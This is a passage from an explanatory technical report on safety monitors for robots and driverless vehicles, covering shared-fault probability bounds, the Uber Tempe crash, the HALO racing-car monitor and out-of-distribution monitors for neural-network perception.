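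To check the third invariant, the monitor uses the controller's commands only as a sign that the controller is still running, and it cannot block them. A controller that keeps sending valid but dangerous commands satisfies this invariant, and the monitor intervenes only if the vehicle then breaks another one.

The monitor stops the vehicle through a separate emergency-stop controller with mechanical brakes. The brakes engage if any of several input signals drops, so a broken wire also stops the vehicle. The monitor controls one of these signals, and the other systems cannot override it.

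The weak point was the reported wheel speeds, which came over a CAN bus from the motion controllers. These devices drive the wheels and measure their rotation with sensors called resolvers. An outside supplier made them, and Wagner and colleagues considered thorough verification infeasible. They identified three ways the readings could go wrong: the hardware could report false values, a change to its built-in software could have unintended effects, or a resolver could fail. A motion controller that drove the wheels too fast while reporting a normal speed would cause the danger and hide it from the monitor.

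The engineers therefore put Hall-effect sensors, which detect rotation magnetically, in the wheel hubs and wired them directly to the monitor. The two speed measurements use different sensors in different places, different electronics and largely separate power supplies, and they reach the monitor by different routes. A fifth invariant requires the two speeds to agree, and the vehicle is stopped if they don't.

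The monitor does not need to identify which measurement is wrong, because stopping is acceptable whichever one it is. Stopping would not be acceptable for a drone in flight, so its monitor would need some way to choose between the measurements. The rule also needs a tolerance, since two sensors rarely agree exactly. A tolerance of 5 percent, for example, would allow an error of up to 4 km/h at 80 km/h. A tighter tolerance would catch smaller errors but cause more unnecessary stops.

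Some errors would still affect both measurements. Resolvers and Hall sensors both measure how fast the wheels turn, so if all the wheels lock on an icy slope, both will indicate that the sliding vehicle is standing still. The controller and the monitor also receive the speed limit from the same operator interface. Its packets contain an error-detection code, but the code cannot detect that the operator has set the switch to the wrong limit.

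The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute calls the monitor "completely independent" of the vehicle's other systems and names the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator as the first vehicle to use it. The monitor has its own computer, sensors and means of braking, but it also reads driving commands and internal wheel speeds, which makes it a white-box monitor. The engineers included the fifth invariant because they recognised that they could not rely on one of those internal sources. The case shows how to find a shared dependency. Wagner and colleagues describe a design and a test plan but report no results, so their paper does not show how often the extra sensors prevented an accident.

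### How much a shared fault costs

A simple calculation shows why one shared sensor can matter more than the quality of the monitor. An accident requires the controller to create a danger and the monitor to miss it. The probability of both is:

P(both fail) = P(controller fails) × P(monitor fails given that the controller has failed)

The last term is the monitor's failure rate counted only in situations where the controller has already failed, rather than the monitor's overall average.

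Suppose the delivery robot's controller creates a danger on 1 delivery in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 danger in 100. If the two fail independently, both fail on 1 delivery in 100,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of the controller's failures come from faults in a scanner that the monitor also uses, and that these faults always mislead the monitor. In the other nine tenths, the monitor still misses 1 danger in 100. The last term becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, so both fail on about 1.1 deliveries in 10,000, about eleven times as many as before.

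Improving the monitor's software hardly helps. Even if the monitor missed only 1 danger in 1,000 when the scanner was working, it and the controller would still both fail on about 1 delivery in 10,000, because the scanner accounts for almost all the remaining accidents. Cutting the scanner's share of controller failures from a tenth to a hundredth would help far more, reducing that rate to 2 in 100,000 with the original monitor.

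A controller and monitor can fail together even if they have separate sensors and share no other components. Suppose the monitor has its own scanner, and 1 delivery in 100 takes place in thick fog. The controller fails on 5 percent of the foggy deliveries and the monitor on half of them. Across all deliveries, the controller fails on 1 in 1,000 and the monitor on 1 in 100. Fog alone then makes both fail on 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 of all deliveries, or 2.5 in 10,000, which is 25 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

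Littlewood and Rushby report that experiments have repeatedly found the same effect in software. Programs that separate teams wrote for the same task did not fail independently, because some inputs were harder than others for all of them. If the average failure probabilities are *p*A and *p*B, the probability that both programs fail is

*p*A × *p*B + Cov(*θ*A, *θ*B)

Here *θ*A and *θ*B are the two programs' chances of failing on a particular input, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the same inputs tend to be difficult for both. In the example, fog makes the covariance positive. Engineers rarely know the covariance, so they cannot calculate a system's reliability just by testing its two parts separately.

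### A bound for a simple monitor

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance for one kind of system, a complex channel A backed up by a channel B so simple that it may contain no faults. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that they were all correct. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor.

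Their argument replaces the probability that B fails on a particular occasion with the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. It has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, it never fails, so the system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, they assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect for good, whatever happens today. If *p*A and *p*B are known, learning that B is imperfect therefore does not change the probability that A fails on this occasion.

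It follows that

P(system fails) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

where *p*A is the probability that A fails when needed and *p*B is now the probability that B is imperfect. The covariance disappears because the difficulty of a situation affects whether a program fails in it, but not whether the program is perfect.

One failure in the final tests proves that B is imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the developers must then replace the whole channel. A mathematical proof that B meets its specification supports the claim that B is perfect but does not establish it, because the specification may be wrong. The *Safe-ROS* monitor, for instance, could satisfy its verified rule of stopping within 5 cm of an obstacle and still be imperfect if the robot needs 10 cm to stop. B includes its sensors, so they must be perfect too. A monitor that is useless in fog is imperfect, so *p*B is 1 and the bound is no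 better than the controller's own failure rate.

Faults that affect both channels need a term of their own. If *C* is their probability, the system's probability of failure is at most about

*C* + *P*A × *P*B

The capital letters stand for the values that an assessor considers reasonable. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 1,000 for *P*A, 1 in 100 for *P*B and 1 in 100,000 for *C*, which makes the total 2 in 100,000. If *P*A and *P*B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of *C*. British nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of 1 in 100,000 on claims about common-cause faults and do not accept lower values, because some doubt about such faults always remains.

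For a controller with a monitor, the corresponding bound on the failure rate is

*M* + *F*A × *P*B

*M* is the rate of failures from anything the two share, such as a sensor, and *F*A is the rate of the controller's other failures. In the delivery robot example, *M* is 1 in 10,000 and *F*A is 9 in 10,000. If the chance that the monitor is imperfect is 1 in 100, the bound is 1.09 in 10,000, the same as in the calculation with the shared scanner. Here, though, the 1 in 100 is the probability that the monitor has any relevant fault, whereas in the earlier calculation it was the share of dangers the monitor misses.

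Assessors must also allow for uncertainty about these probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule that Littlewood developed with Andrey Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 percent sure that A fails less than once in 10,000 times, and 90 percent sure that B's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, the doubts of 5 and 10 percent add up to 15 percent, so the assessor can be 85 percent sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million times. The rule works even if the two doubts are related.

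A controller and its monitor can share faulty logic rather than a sensor. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers were supposed to move fuel between the tanks, but the one in charge could not send its commands. A separate computer measured the fuel levels independently and could raise an alarm, but the aircraft's warning system suppressed that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data and could measure the levels more accurately. The same mistaken test of whether a fuel computer was working kept the faulty one in charge and blocked the alarm. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

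False alarms are a reasonable concern because they can cause harm without any other failure, whereas a missed danger causes harm only if the controller also fails. The controller's low failure rate therefore does not reduce the risk from false alarms. If an unnecessary intervention is dangerous, as it was on Flight 903, the monitor must meet a much stricter standard than one that only alerts a pilot.

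### When a better controller makes the monitor worse

The bound does not help with a monitor that has to recognise obstacles in city traffic, because nobody could plausibly claim that such a monitor is perfect. Engineers might instead measure its coverage, the share of dangerous situations it prevents from becoming accidents. They would then estimate the accident rate by multiplying the controller's rate of dangerous situations by the share the monitor misses. If the controller later improved, they would expect the accident rate to fall in proportion.

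*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this expectation in CARLA, a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car. The monitor contained no machine learning and had its own lidar, which the network did not use. It tracked objects from one scan to the next, estimated how fast the car was approaching them and triggered emergency braking when an object was too close.

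The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through the same 2,400 scenarios, which varied the route and the number of vehicles and pedestrians. Each trip ended at the destination or in a crash. They then replayed every trip with the monitor. If the trip had ended in a crash, they let the monitor brake during the last two seconds and recorded whether it prevented the crash. The table gives results for three of the five versions.

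| Traffic | Version of the network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | First | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | First | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
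| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In tests with twice as many vehicles on the road, the network's fifth version crashed 26 percent less often than its second when neither had the monitor, but 18 percent more often when both had it. The monitor had not changed, but the network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor was good at preventing, and a larger share of those that remained were too hard for the monitor to prevent.

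The last term in the formula for both the controller and the monitor failing is 1 minus the monitor's coverage. In normal traffic, this term rose from 0.24 to 0.43 even though the controller and monitor had separate sensors. This is consistent with the worst-case braking distance, which protects people from any controller provided the monitor's sensor detects them in time. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor sometimes failed to detect the obstacle or braked without preventing a crash, and how often depended on the situations the network got the car into.

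An engineer who measured the coverage with the second version and assumed it still applied to the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over all traffic conditions. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39 percent too low.

The monitor still made every version of the car safer, and the fifth version with the monitor was much safer than the first. The test also favoured the monitor, because unnecessary braking could not cause a crash. In real traffic, a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Terrosi and colleagues note that their simulated car was immature and unrealistically dangerous. Without the monitor, even the best version crashed about every 3.4 km in normal traffic. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is in real vehicles.

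Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the machine-learning component. A company that retrained its delivery robots every month would have to repeat the joint tests each time, even if it had not changed the monitor.

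## What each monitor can tell about the cause of a danger

A monitor can stop the delivery robot in time without information about why the robot is in danger. The monitor of the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator, for instance, covered four faults with one speed check. But which intervention works can depend on the cause. If the planner has requested too high a speed, an interceptor can substitute a lower one. If the motor drive no longer responds to commands, a lower request changes nothing, and the monitor has to apply the brakes or cut the power. Engineers also need to know the cause to decide whether the robot can continue and what to repair.

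### Knowledge, inference and mismatches

*Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems*, a paper from LAAS-CNRS, distinguishes faults in the knowledge a decision mechanism uses, faults in how it draws conclusions from that knowledge, and mismatches between components that exchange information.

The delivery robot may have wrong knowledge. If its map omits steps that builders have just added to a street, even a flawless planner would send the robot over them. The robot may also make a wrong inference. Even with a correct map, a programming error may make the planner miscalculate the clearance beside a pedestrian. A mismatch can also occur between two components that each work as designed. If the planner outputs speeds in km/h and the motor program reads them as m/s, a request for 3.6 km/h (1 m/s) makes the robot drive at 3.6 m/s.

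Safety mechanisms can be mismatched too. *A skill fault model for autonomous systems* describes robot software in which a layer between the planner and the low-level controls turns the plan's objectives into individual actions. Engineers may build fault detection and reactions into any layer or an external device, and no generic technique guarantees that these mechanisms are consistent with each other. For example, one layer might keep retrying a failed turn while another tries to stop the robot because the turn failed.

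A fault can exist long before it causes harm. In *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, Lussier, Chatila and colleagues distinguish a fault from the error and the failure that may follow. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, which is a part of the system's state that can cause a failure. An undetected error is latent. A failure occurs when the system stops delivering correct service.

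The robot's map omits a flight of steps. This fault is dormant while the robot delivers in other streets. It causes an error when the planner works out a route through the street with the steps, because the planner then wrongly treats the pavement as level. The failure occurs when the robot drives onto the steps. To prevent it, a monitor needs some trace of the problem before then.

### Requests and movements

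A danger can show in the command request, in the robot's movement, in both or in neither.

| Request | Movement | Example | Where the danger shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | Still safe | The planner requests 1.5 m/s close to a pedestrian, and the request has not reached the motors | Only in the command messages |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | The motors carry out that request | First in the command messages, then in the movement |
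| Safe | Unsafe | A short circuit in the motor drive speeds the robot up | Only in the movement |
| Safe | Still safe | The planner is using the map without the steps, which are still 50 m away | In neither |

A black-box monitor can detect the dangers in the second and third rows. An interceptor that reads only commands can detect those in the first two, and one that also has a speed sensor can detect those in the first three.

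The mismatch between km/h and m/s can appear in different rows. An interceptor that reads the request as 3.6 km/h will approve it, and the danger will show only when the robot speeds up. If the interceptor reads it as 3.6 m/s, as the motors do, it will refuse it. Designers therefore have to make sure the interceptor interprets each command the same way as the component that carries it out.

The case in the last row is the hardest to deal with. The robot can make a thousand safe deliveries in other streets with the same wrong map, so a record of safe requests is weak evidence that the beliefs behind them are true. To find the error in time, someone has to examine the belief itself. Lussier and colleagues distinguish checks that run during normal service from checks that run while service is suspended, which look for latent errors and dormant faults. For example, the robot's operator could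 compare its map with a recent survey every night. This works because the map is readable. A belief stored only as values inside a neural network may be much harder to check.

Engineers can detect some wrong inferences by comparing two computations. *Tolerance of Design Faults*, by Powell, Arlat and colleagues, describes how the Airbus A320's flight control computers do this. Each computer runs two differently designed programs side by side on the same inputs, and only one of them drives the aircraft's control surfaces. If their results differ, the computer disconnects its output and another computer takes over.

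A disagreement between the two programs reveals a fault even if the wrong output would have been harmless. It does not show which program is at fault, but another computer can take over in flight without that information. If the shared inputs are wrong, both programs may produce the same wrong result.

The method suits calculations with one right answer. Two sound planners may pass a pedestrian on opposite sides, so disagreement between them would not mean either was faulty.

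### Two causes with the same measurements

Suppose the delivery robot is driving steadily at 1 m/s. Its planner may be working normally and requesting that speed several times a second, or it may have frozen, leaving the motors to follow its last command. From outside, the two cases look the same until a pedestrian steps out and only the working planner responds. A monitor that reads the command messages can distinguish them almost immediately, because a frozen planner stops sending them.

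Control engineers call a system observable if someone can work out its internal state from its measurements over time. Let *y*(*t*, *z*) be what the monitor measures at time *t* if the system starts in internal state *z*. Two states *z*₁ and *z*₂ are indistinguishable if

*y*(*t*, *z*₁) = *y*(*t*, *z*₂) for every *t* ≥ 0

The system is observable if every two different states are distinguishable. If two states are indistinguishable, the monitor receives the same data in both cases, so better software cannot tell them apart and the monitor needs another measurement.

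Observability depends on both the robot and what the monitor measures. A white-box monitor that receives the external measurements *y* and the command *u* can distinguish every pair of states that a black-box monitor receiving only *y* can, and possibly more. Without *y*, the white-box monitor is not guaranteed to do as well, because commands alone do not reveal a runaway motor drive.

### Comparing the movement with the command

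A monitor that has both the command and the measured movement can calculate a residual, the difference between the measured behaviour and the behaviour that a model predicts from the command:

*r* = *v*measured − *v*predicted

Suppose a pedestrian is 1.5 m away, so the speed limit is 1 m/s, and the delivery robot is moving at a steady 1.4 m/s. A black-box monitor can detect that the robot is too fast and brake, but its measurements fit at least two explanations. If the planner requested 1.0 m/s, the residual (the difference between requested and actual speed) is 0.4 m/s and the fault is in the drive. If the planner requested 1.4 m/s, the residual is zero because the drive produced the requested speed, and the fault is in the planner's decision.

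Both answers locate the cause only approximately. A residual of 0.4 m/s could also come from a faulty speed sensor or a steep slope, and the monitor would need a second speed sensor and a tilt sensor to distinguish these from a drive fault. A residual of zero does not show whether the map, the program that detects pedestrians or the planner led to the bad request. It can also be misleading if the speed reading is wrong, as with the shared sensor faults already described.

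The prediction has to account for the time the robot takes to respond. If the planner raises its request from 1.0 to 1.4 m/s, a robot that accelerates at 2 m/s² needs 0.2 s to reach the new speed. After 0.1 s it is moving at 1.2 m/s. A monitor that compares this speed directly with the request finds a difference of 0.2 m/s and might report a fault. A model that includes the acceleration predicts 1.2 m/s, so the residual is zero.

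Measurements are never exact, so the monitor also needs a threshold. Suppose it reports a drive fault when the residual exceeds 0.1 m/s. If the drive runs away at 2 m/s² from 1 m/s, the residual crosses that threshold after 0.05 s. A black-box monitor with a limit of 1.5 m/s would detect the runaway only after 0.25 s. But a drive that always ran 5 percent too fast would produce a residual of only 0.05 m/s at a commanded speed of 1 m/s, and the monitor would not report it.

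The speed check in Betzer and colleagues' digital twin made this kind of comparison, and it could not have distinguished the bumps under the robot from a motor defect.

### How long a diagnosis takes

Some faults show no sign when they occur but can be inferred from later events. Engineers who study these faults describe a machine's operation as a sequence of events. The monitor can observe some of these events, but not the fault itself. A fault is diagnosable if, within a bounded delay after it occurs, the observable events rule out every explanation that does not include it.

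To state this exactly, let *s* be any sequence of events that ends with the fault *f*, and let *t* be any possible continuation of *s*. The function *P* removes the events that the monitor cannot observe. The fault *f* is diagnosable if there is a number *n* such that, whenever *t* contains at least *n* events,

every possible sequence *w* with *P*(*w*) = *P*(*st*) contains *f*

In other words, after *n* more events, every sequence of events that could have produced the same observations includes the fault. The same *n* must work for every continuation, including those in which the robot never uses the faulty part.

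While the delivery robot drives without braking, a monitor that measures speed and distance receives the same observations whether the brakes are good or worn. The robot might drive without braking for any length of time, so no *n* is large enough, and the fault is not diagnosable. Engineers can make it diagnosable by having the robot brake briefly every ten minutes and measuring how fast it slows down. The monitor can then detect worn brakes within about ten minutes.

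A bounded delay can still be too long, because the robot may need its brakes before the next test. For an immediately dangerous fault, such as a runaway drive, it is safer to brake first and diagnose afterwards.

A monitor with access to commands can sometimes diagnose a fault. When the robot is moving at 1.4 m/s, a monitor that also reads the requested speed can distinguish a drive fault from a decision fault once the robot's speed has had time to respond.

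### Health signals on a racing car

Programs inside a controller can also send signals about their own condition. Harder, Kulkarni and Behl (2025) describe HALO, a white-box safety monitor that uses such signals on a full-size driverless racing car. It consists of several programs that run alongside the driving software. The car competed in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a university competition in which cars can reach about 280 km/h. Harder and colleagues divide the faults they expect into three kinds.

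| Kind of fault | Example | How HALO detects it | Expected frequency | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Node health | A program crashes or hangs | Its regular "heartbeat" messages stop | At most about once a season | A crash is likely without immediate action |
| Data health | Position data are late or inaccurate | It checks arrival times, ranges and accuracy estimates | At least once a week | Less safety, but no immediate risk of a crash |
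| Behavioural safety | The car merges too soon after overtaking | It applies racing rules and requires repeated distance readings | Every time the car is on the track | A crash is likely without immediate action |

Each signal has its own time limit. The car stops if it receives no satellite position data for 0.5 s, during which it travels 20 m at a typical racing speed of 40 m/s. The limits for radio messages are longer, at 10 s for the team's base station and 25 s for race control, because parts of the track have poor radio coverage. Shorter radio limits would detect a real loss of contact sooner but would also stop the car in places where the radio always drops out.

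HALO chooses how to stop the car based on which program failed. It normally stops the car gradually, because locking the brakes at high speed can make the car spin. If the steering program fails, the speed controller can still do this. If the speed controller fails, HALO sends a moderate braking command directly to the program that passes commands to the hardware. If that program fails, no braking command can reach the hardware, and the remaining option is to shut off the engine. A monitor that measured only the car's movement could not determine which of these methods still worked.

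Harder and colleagues give one example of each kind of fault from recordings made on the track. In the first, the program that estimates the car's position from satellite, motion and wheel-speed data reported a variance of 0.124, just above the limit of 0.1225 (the square of 0.35 m), while the variance of the satellite data stayed below 0.0001. HALO switched to the satellite data, which arrived 20 times a second instead of 100, and the car continued more slowly. This check relies on the program's own estimate of its error, so a wrong position with a small estimated error would pass.

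In the second example, the program that selects the best position data crashed. HALO waited 0.5 s in case the program's heartbeat was just late, then took over and passed satellite data to the controls. When the program that supplied the position also crashed, HALO brought the car to a gradual stop.

The third example happened during overtaking. The car had to be at least 30 m ahead of its opponent before it returned to the inside line. The perception software missed the opponent several times while the opponent was still in front, and several times wrongly reported that it was safely behind. HALO allows the return only if a set number of the most recent distance readings exceed 30 m, so it waited until the software consistently placed the opponent about 53 m behind.

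Heartbeats would not have revealed this third fault. The programs were running and sending messages on time, but some of the messages were wrong.

The examples show HALO responding to real faults on a real car, but not how many faults it missed or how often it stopped the car unnecessarily. Harder and colleagues had too little track time for systematic tests. They also assume the monitors themselves work. Two of HALO's programs check each other's heartbeats, which detects a crash in either program but not a mistake in its rules.

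### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the system's internal log.

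| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | Where it expected her to go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere: stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere: stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
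| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere: stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere: stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In the LAAS terms, the first defect resembles a mismatch between classifying objects and tracking them, and the second was missing knowledge, although the NTSB does not use these categories.

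At 1.5 s before the impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 s, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second.

Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the system still could not avoid a collision within its braking limits after one second, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than braking hard to lessen the impact.

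The alert sounded 0.2 s before the impact. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds and began to steer 0.02 s before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while visually distracted by a mobile phone. It named Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

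The car, a Volvo XC90, also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other, and because the brake module could not prioritize one system's braking commands over the other's.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done in 20 scenarios that varied the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 s before the impact, and emergency braking would have started 1.4 s before it. With no action by the operator, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 scenarios because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

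These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also tested the scenario physically, on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing its abilities removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority, so both systems could run together. Uber also removed the one-second delay and made its software keep an object's history when reclassifying it.

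### What monitors could have detected in Tempe

The NTSB did not compare black-box and white-box monitors, so their likely performance is an inference from its log.

Volvo's emergency braking comes closest to a black-box monitor, because it had its own radar and camera and could brake without input from Uber's software. In the simulations it started braking only 0.2 s before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Most of its advantage came from braking immediately instead of waiting one second, as Uber's software did.

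Such a monitor could have detected that a collision was imminent, but not why Uber's system was failing to prevent it. The car began to slow about 1.5 s before the impact because, according to the log, its planned route included a right turn. An outside observer might have mistaken this for a response to the pedestrian.

Until 1.5 s before the impact, Uber's software predicted that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's path. An interceptor that relied on this prediction would have had little basis for rejecting a request to continue at about 72 km/h. At 1.2 s before the impact, it could have detected both the emergency and the suppressed braking. It could then have alerted the operator a second earlier than Uber's system did, or started braking itself.

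Cancelling the delay alone would have achieved little. According to the logged speeds, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian at that moment, travelling at 70 km/h. Because Uber's limits allowed braking to increase by only 5 m/s² each second, the car needed 1.4 s to reach its maximum permitted deceleration of 7 m/s². Ignoring any delay in the brakes, it would have hit her at about 56 km/h. With 7 m/s² available immediately, the impact speed would have been about 28 km/h. An interceptor would have needed the authority both to cancel the delay and to exceed Uber's limit on how fast braking could increase.

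A monitor for crashed programs and missing data would probably have found nothing, since Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. A monitor that read the perception messages would have had a better chance, because the pedestrian's classification had already changed twice by 4.2 s before the impact and kept changing. If this monitor had kept its own record of positions, it could have detected that the supposedly new objects lay along one continuous path towards the car's lane. It could then have slowed the car or alerted the operator several seconds before the impact.

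That rule is easy to write after the crash, but perception software may often change its classification of harmless objects, and a monitor that braked each time would cause the false alarms that Uber was trying to avoid. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so engineers could have tested the rule on recordings of ordinary trips to see how often it would have braked unnecessarily.

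## Monitoring neural networks and software agents from outside and inside

In the Tempe crash, Uber's perception software misclassified a pedestrian even though the software was running normally and sending valid messages. Neural networks are especially prone to such errors, and researchers have developed monitors that work from outside the network, inside it, or both.

### Valid messages with the wrong content

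Suppose a neural network in the delivery robot sorts objects in the camera image into pedestrians, cyclists and lamp posts. It computes a raw score *z* for each class and turns the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

*p*ᵢ = e^*z*ᵢ / Σⱼ e^*z*ⱼ

If a network gives a pedestrian in a long dark coat scores of 2 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 6 for lamp post, it reports a lamp post with 98 percent confidence. The message arrives on time and its percentages add up to 100. An interceptor that relies on this message will let the robot pass as close to the pedestrian as it would to a real lamp post.

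Softmax only ensures that the numbers are positive and add up to one, so the 98 percent is not the probability that the network is right. If a dog crosses the pavement, the network still divides 100 percent among its three classes, none of which is correct.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2025 survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, gives another reason why testing alone cannot eliminate such errors. A network learns from examples, so there is no full specification to check it against. A plain distance sensor avoids this problem but cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, so a car that relied on it alone would have to stop for everything.

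The survey sorts monitors for neural networks by where they get their information.

| Source of information | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network itself, trained to report its own uncertainty | A network that can answer "don't know" | Changing the monitor means retraining the network |
| The network's input | A check for unfamiliar camera images | Gives no information about how the network interprets the image |
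| Values inside the network | A check for unusual activity in one layer | It is hard to know which layer to choose |
| The network's output | A check for objects that flicker in and out of successive frames | The output contains less detail than the inner layers |
| Another sensor | Comparing detected objects with lidar points | Works for shapes and positions, but not for pure classification |

Ferreira and colleagues do not rank these methods, because published results conflict. In one of their earlier comparisons, several methods performed poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

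### Scoring an image from outside the network

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it on images from ordinary driving, so it rebuilds similar images well and usually distorts unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction error measures the distortion:

*e*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

Here *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, *x̂*ᵢ its brightness in the rebuilt image and *n* the number of pixels.

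If a camera has only two pixels, and they were equally bright in every training image, the autoencoder can store just their average. It rebuilds brightnesses of 0.6 and 0.6 with an error of 0. If a shadow falls across one side and the brightnesses are 0.9 and 0.1, it rebuilds both as 0.5, and the error is 0.16.

The monitor raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers record the errors during normal driving, fit a statistical distribution to them and choose a value that errors in normal driving should rarely exceed. At one verdict per second, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, which would be far too often for a delivery robot that stopped at every alarm.

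A monitor that scores images from the driving network's own camera is a white-box monitor, even though it works from outside the network. If it used a separate camera, it would be a black-box monitor, but it would score slightly different images from those the network receives.

### Scoring the activity inside

Each artificial neuron in a network outputs a number, its activation. For a given layer, engineers can record the activations that the training images produce and then measure how far a new image's activations lie from them. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

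*d*(*a*) = √((*a* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*))

Here *a* is the list of activations, *μ* is their average over the training images, and *Σ* is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to legs and one that responds to heads. In the training images of pedestrians, the two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation *ρ* of 0.8. If *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ are the neurons' differences from their averages, in standard deviations, the formula becomes:

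*d*² = (*δ*₁² − 2*ρδ*₁*δ*₂ + *δ*₂²)/(1 − *ρ*²)

A pedestrian close to the camera might raise both the head and leg activations by one standard deviation, which gives a distance of 1.05. Someone carrying a large box in front of their face might raise the leg activation by one standard deviation and lower the head activation by one. Neither value is unusual alone, but the combination is, so the distance is 3.16.

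A real layer may have thousands of neurons, so engineers often compress the activations before measuring distance. They may also replace the single average with several clusters, because pedestrians, cars and empty roads produce different patterns.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Both scores measure how unusual something is. The network may still recognise the person behind the box from the legs alone. The pedestrian in the dark coat may produce exactly the activations of an average lamp post, so the distance is zero even though the network is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by whether they detect wrong predictions rather than unusual inputs.

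In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) tested a simulated robot arm in 1,400 trials, changing the camera angle, lighting, background, wording of the instructions or other conditions. The robot completed its task in 751 trials, so a monitor that stopped it for every unfamiliar input would have interrupted more successes than failures.

Researchers often use the AUROC to measure how well a score separates failures from successes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) measured how unusual a driving network's internal image features were and used this to predict poor plans, with an AUROC of 0.500. For a different network, which draws maps of the lanes around a car, the best score of this kind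 reached 0.729. How well unusual features predict failures can therefore depend on the network, so engineers have to test this for the one they use.

### SelfOracle, ThirdEye and ensembles

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, an early autoencoder-based monitor. In 72 simulated drives, it predicted 77 percent of crashes and departures from the road, up to 6 s ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent in normal driving. ThirdEye (2022) uses the driving network's internals to compute an attention map, which shows the parts of the image that most influenced the steering.

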